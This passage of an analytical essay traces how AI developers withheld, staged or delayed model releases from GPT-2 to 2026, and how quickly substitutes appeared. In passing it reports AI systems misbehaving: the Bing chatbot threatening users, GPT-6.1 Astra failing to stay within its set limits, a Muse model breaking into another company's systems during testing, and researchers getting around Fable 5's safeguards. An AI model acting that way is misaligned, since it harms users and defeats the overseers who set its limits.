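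The underlying research did not slow down. In August 2019 the chip maker Nvidia trained a model of the same kind as GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many. It published its training code but did not release the trained model. By November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models than GPT-2, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

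### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many language researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, described the academic reaction as largely negative. Critics said the model was nothing special and OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype. In posts collected by the technology news site Packt Hub, the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing others from checking its work. The AI researcher Mark Riedl called the model good work but thought that withholding it inflated its importance.

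OpenAI did have defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay published in The Gradient at the time, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to start considering misuse before they published.

OpenAI's reply was more about future models than about GPT-2. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed in AI. Some sceptics partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, did not think the staged release was useful for a model so easy to copy, but expected it to set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

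The charge is hard to settle because, as Clark argued, a precedent works only if people hear about it. A lab that wanted to establish a norm would therefore have announced its decision as loudly as one that wanted headlines. Their behaviour afterwards was more likely to differ. OpenAI spent nine months on partnerships, detection research and public reports before making the model freely available. That looks like more work than a publicity stunt requires, though the attention surely didn't hurt the company.

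Cohen's more practical objection was that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI had reduced this problem in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each of the four versions, enough for outsiders to train a detector. But they still could not fine-tune the full model, as a determined propagandist would.

The dispute resurfaced in March 2025, when OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety that presented its caution over GPT-2 as part of an earlier way of thinking. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He saw the staged release as an early form of the gradual deployment that OpenAI now favoured, and as a sensible response to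 what people knew in 2019.

OpenAI did not publish the weights (trained parameters) of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. From June 2020 it sold access through an *API*, a connection that lets other companies' software use a model running on OpenAI's computers. In a later comment to the American government, OpenAI said it had done this because the income would pay for research and because it could respond to misuse, which is impossible once anyone can download a model. Withholding the weights now served its commercial interest as well as caution. AI21 Labs offered a model of similar size through its own API in August 2021. It took about two years for a model of that size to become openly downloadable, when the BLOOM project released one in July 2022. EleutherAI, which Leahy had helped to found a year after he withheld his copy of GPT-2, was one of the groups working towards an open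 equivalent.

### The image generators of 2022

Between April and June 2022, OpenAI and Google announced three leading image generators and released none of them to the general public at launch. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April. It admitted a few hundred people at first, then added up to about a thousand a week from a waiting list, and it used filters to block violent and sexual pictures. Google presented Imagen in May and Parti in June but released neither. Its researchers cited possible misuse, as well as stereotypes and offensive material in the web images they had trained the models on.

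The two companies' restraint kept image generators from the public only until the summer. Midjourney, a small independent lab, opened its generator to the public in July. The London company Stability AI went further with Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from 22 August and run on a good home computer. The model came with a removable filter and a licence that prohibited harmful uses.

Stability AI had also planned to release its model in stages. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), it first offered the model only on its own servers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Staged release depends on keeping the unreleased version secure, and a leak can end it before a competitor releases a similar model.

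OpenAI began to widen access in July, before Stable Diffusion's public release, when it started inviting a million people from the waiting list and charging for extra images. It dropped the waiting list on 28 September, five weeks after that release, and credited safety systems it had improved by watching how people used the model. That explanation may be true, but OpenAI was also losing users to free alternatives by then, and competition probably brought the date forward.

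Google waited much longer. In November 2022 it let a limited group of people use Imagen in two demonstrations, to design cities and cartoon monsters. Business customers gained access during 2023, and Google added an Imagen model to its chatbot, Bard, only in February 2024. The open release of Stable Diffusion thus did not force every developer to follow at once. Google's delay hardly limited what the public could do, because Stable Diffusion became available three months after Google announced Imagen. But Imagen followed complicated instructions better and could put legible words into a picture, which the first Stable Diffusion rarely managed, so people who wanted those abilities had to wait longer.

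### Voice cloning and OpenAI's open-weight model

A substitute voice-cloning tool was on sale before the first of these two slowdowns began. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a speaker from a two-second recording. It published a paper but withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. The start-up ElevenLabs had offered voice cloning to the public since January. Its tool needed a longer recording, but within days people were using it to make celebrities appear to read out hateful texts, and the company restricted the feature to paying customers.

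In March 2024 OpenAI publicly described Voice Engine, which can clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but limited access to a small group of partners. It said that it would decide about a wider release after a public discussion, and it urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary election, and investigators traced the voice to ElevenLabs's software. People could already misuse a competitor's product, so withholding Voice Engine could not remove the danger that worried OpenAI. A year after the announcement, OpenAI had still not released it widely.

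A shorter delay followed in 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twice postponed the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he said that researchers had found something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, with the release due the following week, he said that the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take a model back once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released two versions, under the name gpt-oss, on 5 August, so the delay on safety grounds lasted about three weeks.

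Users who wanted a strong open-weight model did not have to wait for OpenAI's. Two Chinese companies had already released theirs: DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's second postponement. In safety tests, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and compared the result with existing open models. They found at most a small increase in biological capability. A developer can truthfully say that its model adds little danger when rivals have already released something similar, so each release makes the next one easier to justify.

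### When three companies stopped selling to the police

Three companies limited sales of facial recognition over four days in June 2020. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its system, Rekognition. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

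IBM's move may well have put pressure on the other two companies to follow so quickly, but all three had the same reason to act, and each might have done so that week even if the others had not. A police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd on 25 May, protests had spread across the country, and research since 2018 had shown that commercial face analysis made far more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

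The police could still buy facial recognition from other companies. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, said it would continue, and so did established suppliers such as the Japanese company NEC. Clearview reported a 26% jump in searches on the day after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The companies that withdrew were very large and earned little from this business, while the specialists had much more to lose. Microsoft said it had not been selling to police departments. Three competitors can therefore all withdraw and still leave the market supplied, if the companies that depend on the product keep selling it.

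Amazon had hoped that Congress would pass rules within a year. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 the company extended its ban indefinitely. The bans lasted, unlike the limits on DALL-E 2, perhaps because the companies gave up little by keeping them.

### How soon a substitute appeared

The gaps below run from the date a developer announced a model or a limit to the date the public, or in the last case the police, could get something similar elsewhere. What counts as similar is a judgement, most of all for Imagen and Voicebox.

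| What the developer held back | First similar product from someone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| DALL-E 2 | Midjourney, July 2022 | 3 months |
| Imagen | Midjourney, July 2022 | 2 months |
| Parti | Midjourney, July 2022 | Under 1 month |
| Voicebox and Voice Engine | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None |
| gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | None |
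| Facial recognition for police | Clearview AI, NEC and others | None |

In most of these cases the developer had a lead of a few months at most, and in several it had none. The list probably overstates how quickly substitutes arrive, since people remember a withheld model best when somebody else soon releases a similar one. It also omits any model that a company never announced.

The harm a delay prevented depends on how many people would have misused the withheld model but did not use the substitute, because it was worse, cost more or was harder to find. Release dates do not show this number. It could be large even if the substitute was already available when the model was withheld. Meta, for example, could have offered a voice cloner to billions of people, whereas ElevenLabs was a young company that few had heard of. The number could also be close to zero, if the people most intent on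 fraud were the first to find the substitute.

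## Chatbots held back and then released, 2022 to 2023

In the autumn of 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were each holding back a language model they could have released. They had no agreement to wait, and outsiders knew little about two of the three models. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on a weaker model than the one the company was holding back. Within four months, all three companies had launched the systems they had held back.

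| Company | System held back | Existed by | Launched | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA | May 2021 | 21 March 2023, as Bard | 22 months |
| Anthropic | Claude | Spring or summer 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6 to 12 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months |

### Three separate decisions to wait

Google waited the longest to release its chatbot. In May 2021 it presented LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, at its annual developer conference. It warned that such models can absorb biases, repeat hateful speech and spread misleading information, and it called minimising these risks its highest priority. From August 2022 it let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app limited to a few narrow tasks. In one, the model had to keep every conversation about dogs.

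Some of Google's engineers thought this was too careful. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on the chatbot from early on, pressed for a release, then left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Their company opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

When ChatGPT appeared, Google at first defended its caution. Five days after the launch, James Manyika, a senior vice president, was still stressing the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" in AI (Robison, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*, 2022). But Google's employees worried about falling behind when the company had similar technology in-house, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023*. At a staff meeting in December, they asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that the company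 faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a small start-up did, so it had to move more conservatively (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot, *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer*, 2022). Because people rely on Google for correct answers, Dean's reason combined concern for users with concern for the search business.

Anthropic explained why it had held Claude back only near the end of the delay, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March. According to the document, the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. Anthropic presents this choice as part of a general policy of not speeding up progress in AI capabilities, which also led it not to publish most of its capabilities research. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and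 the best public systems had narrowed.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said that the company had delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo writes that training ended in the summer of 2022, a few months after the date given in Anthropic's document. The two dates may refer to different versions of the model.

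OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and adjusting it. In its launch report, OpenAI described how outside experts had tested the model in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. One finding was that GPT-4, combined with outside data, could potentially help someone identify private individuals. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often and asked forecasters how the release might affect a race between developers. It put the length of this work at six months in one document and eight in another. About seven months passed between the end of training and the launch.

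This was the most ordinary of the three waits, because every developer tests and adjusts a model after pretraining. It counts as a slowdown only to the extent that safety work added time beyond what OpenAI needed to finish the product, and outsiders cannot tell how much time it added.

### How ChatGPT ended the waiting

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and did not expect it to attract much attention. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, and OpenAI was already selling access to models in that family, so the company probably saw little new danger in releasing it.

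Fear of competitors may also have played a part. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They also hoped to learn from users how to improve GPT-4, and they gave staff about two weeks to release ChatGPT. If that account is right, OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly because rivals might release the models they were holding back, and the launch then ended their restraint. OpenAI could guess that rivals had such models, but it could not know how long they would withhold them.

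Few people had a say in the decision to release ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, said that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The Daily Journal reported that she repeated the claim in testimony that jurors heard in May 2026. The board, whose job was to oversee OpenAI in the public interest, therefore had no chance to ask beforehand how other companies might react.

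ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million by the end of January. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December and moved teams onto AI products, according to the New York Times, and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to review its plans. Google also created a "green lane" to speed up internal safety and ethics reviews of new products. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told employees that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and search, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot.

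On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Dean had been right to warn about the risk to Google's reputation. Google still opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tried Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI ethics team had overruled colleagues who judged it unready. She said the decision had not been hers alone.

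Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening some users, and on 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company confirmed in March that Bing had been using GPT-4 from the start, which meant some members of the public had been talking to a version of the model five weeks before OpenAI launched it.

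OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, and Anthropic launched Claude the same day.

### Did Anthropic's wait gain any time?

In February 2026 Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" from Anthropic's decision, according to NDTV. He also said the decision was very expensive, because the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

That gain can have been at most about three months if, as Perrigo writes, ChatGPT appeared some three months after Amodei decided to hold Claude back. Anthropic kept waiting until March, but the public already had a capable chatbot, so the rest of the delay did not postpone the arrival of one. If Claude was ready in the spring, the maximum rises to six months or a little more. Amodei's "few months" is therefore plausible as a maximum.

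Even an estimate of three months assumes that releasing Claude would have started the race, which is far from certain. Anthropic had about 50 employees and could hardly have served millions of users. Other chatbots were already available. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022, and Character.AI followed in September. In November Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days of criticism. None of these releases made Google change course. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and good enough that people kept using it. Claude might not have found the same audience even if it had been all of these things.

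Claude may even have hastened ChatGPT's development. One outside critic of Anthropic guessed that there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but no published document confirms this. Amodei said in a 2026 interview that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", but he may have meant their own models. Competitors who know about a withheld model have a reason to hurry even if nobody has released anything.

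Any time the world gained also had a political drawback, because a later start to the race would presumably have delayed regulators' attention too. As Perrigo notes, ChatGPT drew regulators' attention to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and in July 2023 he was able to warn senators about them in person.

Anthropic lost the consumer market by delaying its chatbot, but it remained competitive. Many people who worked on AI safety took the delay as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money, and by the middle of 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion and grown to around 500 employees. Amodei compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma in which the market punishes responsible companies.

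### CSET's judgement and the dispute at OpenAI

Toner was still a director of OpenAI in October 2023, when CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a study of costly signals that she co-wrote. The paper compared Anthropic's delay with OpenAI's report on the risks of GPT-4. It argued that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released a similar product, had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to provoke. The paper found the signal credible because Anthropic gave up revenue, which it called an instalment cost, without expecting to win it back through a larger market share.

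*Decoding Intentions* is more critical of OpenAI's signals. According to the paper, researchers found the GPT-4 report useful, but the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The launch created urgency at other large companies, which tried to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Google, for example, created a "green lane" for faster reviews.

CSET's view of Anthropic seems too generous in two ways. The company did not publicly explain its delay until March 2023, so most outsiders could not have read the delay as a signal while it lasted, and they could not check the explanation afterwards. Anthropic also wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become "smaller", which implies that Claude was still ahead when the company released it, and this is a weaker kind of restraint than waiting for a rival to catch up.

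Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper, and that it endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He added that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". The New York Times saw the email, according to Futurism. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis, though she told the board that she wished she had phrased some of it better. Senior people at OpenAI then discussed whether to remove her.

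On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after staff threatened to leave in large numbers, and Toner resigned. She has since said that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when he began lying to some of them to push her out, and that this further damaged their trust in him. Hetzner writes that OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about her account.

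The matter came up again in 2026, when a court heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so." The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards making money, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the paper.

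Altman's email is better evidence than the trial about how a company responds to a rival's restraint. He treated a public comparison with a more cautious competitor as harmful to OpenAI. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on this kind of embarrassment. But Altman first responded by objecting to the comparison, which a company can do without becoming more cautious.

### The letter asking for a six-month pause

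The day after Bard opened, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI.

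No major developer announced that it would comply. In April Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This may have met the letter's main request, but he did not present it as compliance, and OpenAI kept developing GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Musk had set up a new AI company, xAI, in the month he signed the letter, and it released its first model in November.

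Rivals were working to catch up with GPT-4 throughout that year, but no public model clearly overtook it during those six months. Anthropic did not release Claude 3, by some measures the most capable system then available, until March 2024, according to Perrigo. Release dates alone therefore can't show whether developers had paused or were still behind.

The letter asked for a joint pause, so any large developer could defeat it by continuing its work. It also came when Google had just lost ground to ChatGPT and had the most to lose by stopping. The letter did not persuade everyone who feared advanced AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi calls it a mistake and notes that he said so at the time.

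### How much one launch explains

Google had kept LaMDA from the general public for 18 months when ChatGPT appeared, and it opened Bard less than four months later. Reports from inside the company directly link Bard's release to ChatGPT's. This is one of the clearest cases of one developer's launch changing what another did, and it is roughly what the unilateralist's curse predicts.

But Google had not reacted this way when Character.AI and Meta released their chatbots, so a release alone was not enough. The company was responding to ChatGPT's enormous audience, Microsoft's challenge to its search business and employees who could see what they had failed to ship. In Askell and colleagues' terms, ChatGPT meant that a company stood to lose much more by being the only careful one. Google might have made the same calculation if a very popular chatbot had come from a firm that had never practised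 restraint.

The need to raise money also favored release. In January 2023 Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, and Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic around the same time. Anthropic needed such sums to train its next models and would have found them harder to raise without a product to sell, so it probably could not have kept Claude in-house much longer, whatever its rivals did.

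Developers might soon have stopped holding back their chatbots even without ChatGPT. OpenAI already planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, and Google had begun to let outsiders try LaMDA. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later in any case. He had reason to play down how far Google had fallen behind, but the 2022 tests make his account believable. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Bard's launch forward by some months, and its larger effect may have been on how carefully Google prepared the launch.

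## Models withheld or restricted in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, described what it could do and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic had held back a model before, but not publicly. By the end of November, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic had limited or postponed other models.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its general ability to write and reason about code. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system with a reputation for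 security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic reported both flaws to the developers, who fixed them before the announcement.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would release them without precautions, so it wanted the people who maintain important software to have Mythos first and fix any flaws they could. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and Amazon's cloud division, and to more than 40 other organisations. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

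In cybersecurity, choosing who can use a model probably works better than training it to refuse. Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws, so a model that refuses to look for them is of little use to either. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* contrasts this with biology, where attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders, but a model can refuse dangerous requests without hurting the defenders.

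Two of the partners, Google and Microsoft, also compete with Anthropic in AI. They could use Mythos while the public could not, so they could still see what it was capable of. It is unclear whether this made them hurry or be more careful.

Anthropic gave up only some potential revenue by withholding Mythos. It kept selling its other models and released at least two new versions of Claude Opus during the spring. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Mythos and $125 per million it wrote.

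### The evidence that the model was dangerous

There was more outside evidence for the danger of Mythos than there had been for GPT-2, though critics dismissed the warnings about both models as advertising. The UK's AI Security Institute runs two simulations of multi-step cyberattacks, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both from start to end. The institute has no model of its own to sell, but its simulations do not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

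Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model. XBOW, a security company, called Mythos a "significant step up over all existing models" on the company's own test. Mythos also came first on two new academic tests of the ability to exploit flaws, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

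Mozilla's result is probably the most persuasive of these, because its engineers had to confirm each flaw before fixing it. The flaws Mythos found could be inspected before anyone decided about a public release, whereas the danger from GPT-2 had been a prediction.

### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, a little over six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 by then. About 91% of those checked were real, and 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

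Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%, of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The 14% figure is low partly because developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Anthropic also thought its count missed some unannounced repairs.

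These numbers complicate the case for withholding a model. The time gained before attackers have something similar is useful only to the extent that people can repair flaws in it, and by May defenders were short of engineers' time. Business customers who scanned their code with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 had used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they could change their own code without waiting for volunteers. So the strongest model was not always what defenders needed most. But slow repairs are also a reason for a longer delay.

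Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations to the project, from more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

### The public release and the government's order

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". Seven days later, on 9 June, it put its first Mythos-class model on general sale as Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Either the safeguards were almost finished on 2 June, or the company released the model with weaker safeguards than it had described.

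Anthropic built Fable 5 as a guarded version of Mythos 5, a more capable model that at first went only to selected partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not designed Mythos 5 to be "safe for general use". Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview. In June, the public therefore got most of what the new models could do, but not their full ability to attack software. Anthropic continued to restrict access to that ability, and in October it created three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

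On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic by letter to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it.

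Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed on sale. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, the dispute started when Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a filter to block that method, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

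The government required this suspension, so it was not a unilateral slowdown. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown, so Anthropic decided how widely to apply it. But the company would not have withdrawn the model that day without the order, and it saw no narrower way to comply.

### How much of its lead Anthropic gave up

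In October Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). One was to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release until June, although it had had them since February. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a controversy over draft AI legislation.

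One test of this claim is how soon anyone else had a comparable model. The table counts months from February, and the counts are approximate because Amodei did not give an exact day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since February |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected partners | 1 to 2 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 3 to 4 |
| By 1 July | The US government has asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners | 4 to 5 |
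| October | Anthropic says that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting flaws | 7 to 8 |

The request about GPT-5.6 mentioned in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) suggests that officials saw a similar danger in an OpenAI model by the end of June. If GPT-5.6 was comparable, Anthropic could have had the market to itself for four or five months by releasing at once. Waiting until 9 June cut that to about three weeks, and the government's order made Fable 5 unavailable for most of that time. On these assumptions, Amodei's "significant chunk" is fair and may even be an understatement.

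These assumptions favor him, though. An official request shows that the government was worried, but it does not measure a model's ability. Anthropic would also have needed some weeks for ordinary testing anyway, so caution explains only part of the four months. The company publicly attributed nine weeks of that time to safety, from the April announcement to the June release.

The lead Anthropic lost was also mainly in sales. The company and its partners could use Mythos throughout, and if its engineers used the model to build later ones, the hold may have slowed its technical progress little or not at all. Amodei repeated the broader claim in his November essay, writing that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi replied that the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times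 events leave it no choice.

The comparison with GLM-5.3 is more useful for judging what the public gained. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, its users can remove whatever safeguards it has. If it nearly matches Mythos at exploiting flaws, software maintainers had about six months from the start of Project Glasswing before a similar ability was freely available. The Brown students took about as long to copy GPT-2.

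On 2 June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. It judged that one Chinese developer was nearly there after four months. That assessment covered only one developer and one kind of task, so the developer's model could still be far behind on others. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has some interest in stressing how close Chinese models are. Even so, the finding fits the usual estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones.

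### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also paused some training that month. Altman wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if a model's abilities got ahead of its safety.

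On 1 September, according to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities. OpenAI set no end date for this limit but planned to widen access through a programme for security work. It could still sell Astra for everything else, so the restriction probably cost it much less than delaying the whole model would have.

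OpenAI's two versions of Astra looked much like Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but OpenAI offered both from the beginning. Anthropic had taken nine weeks to follow its restricted model with a public one that had safeguards. Developers may have become better at building such safeguards over the summer.

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised concerns, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The new version had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in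 internal tests.

OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone outside the company because it might do something unauthorised even for a careful user. Selling only to trusted customers made sense for Mythos and the first Astra, where the main fear was that the wrong person would use the model, but it would not solve this problem. Beaumont's report gives no new release date. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

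The announcement came a week after OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. The company was under considerable outside pressure to show restraint, so the decision does not show what it would have done without that pressure.

### Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Meta's delay is harder to assess. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A month earlier Meta had disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a security test, which may have prompted the delay. The delay did not cover the whole series, since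 Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first limited who could use it, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. This is the weakest of the year's cases because companies also limit early access to find faults or ration computing power. An initial limit is little evidence of a safety concern unless the company gives that as the reason. Google did not hold back for long in general. It rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which also quotes a complaint that Google was not slowing down at all.

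### Anthropic's hold on new releases

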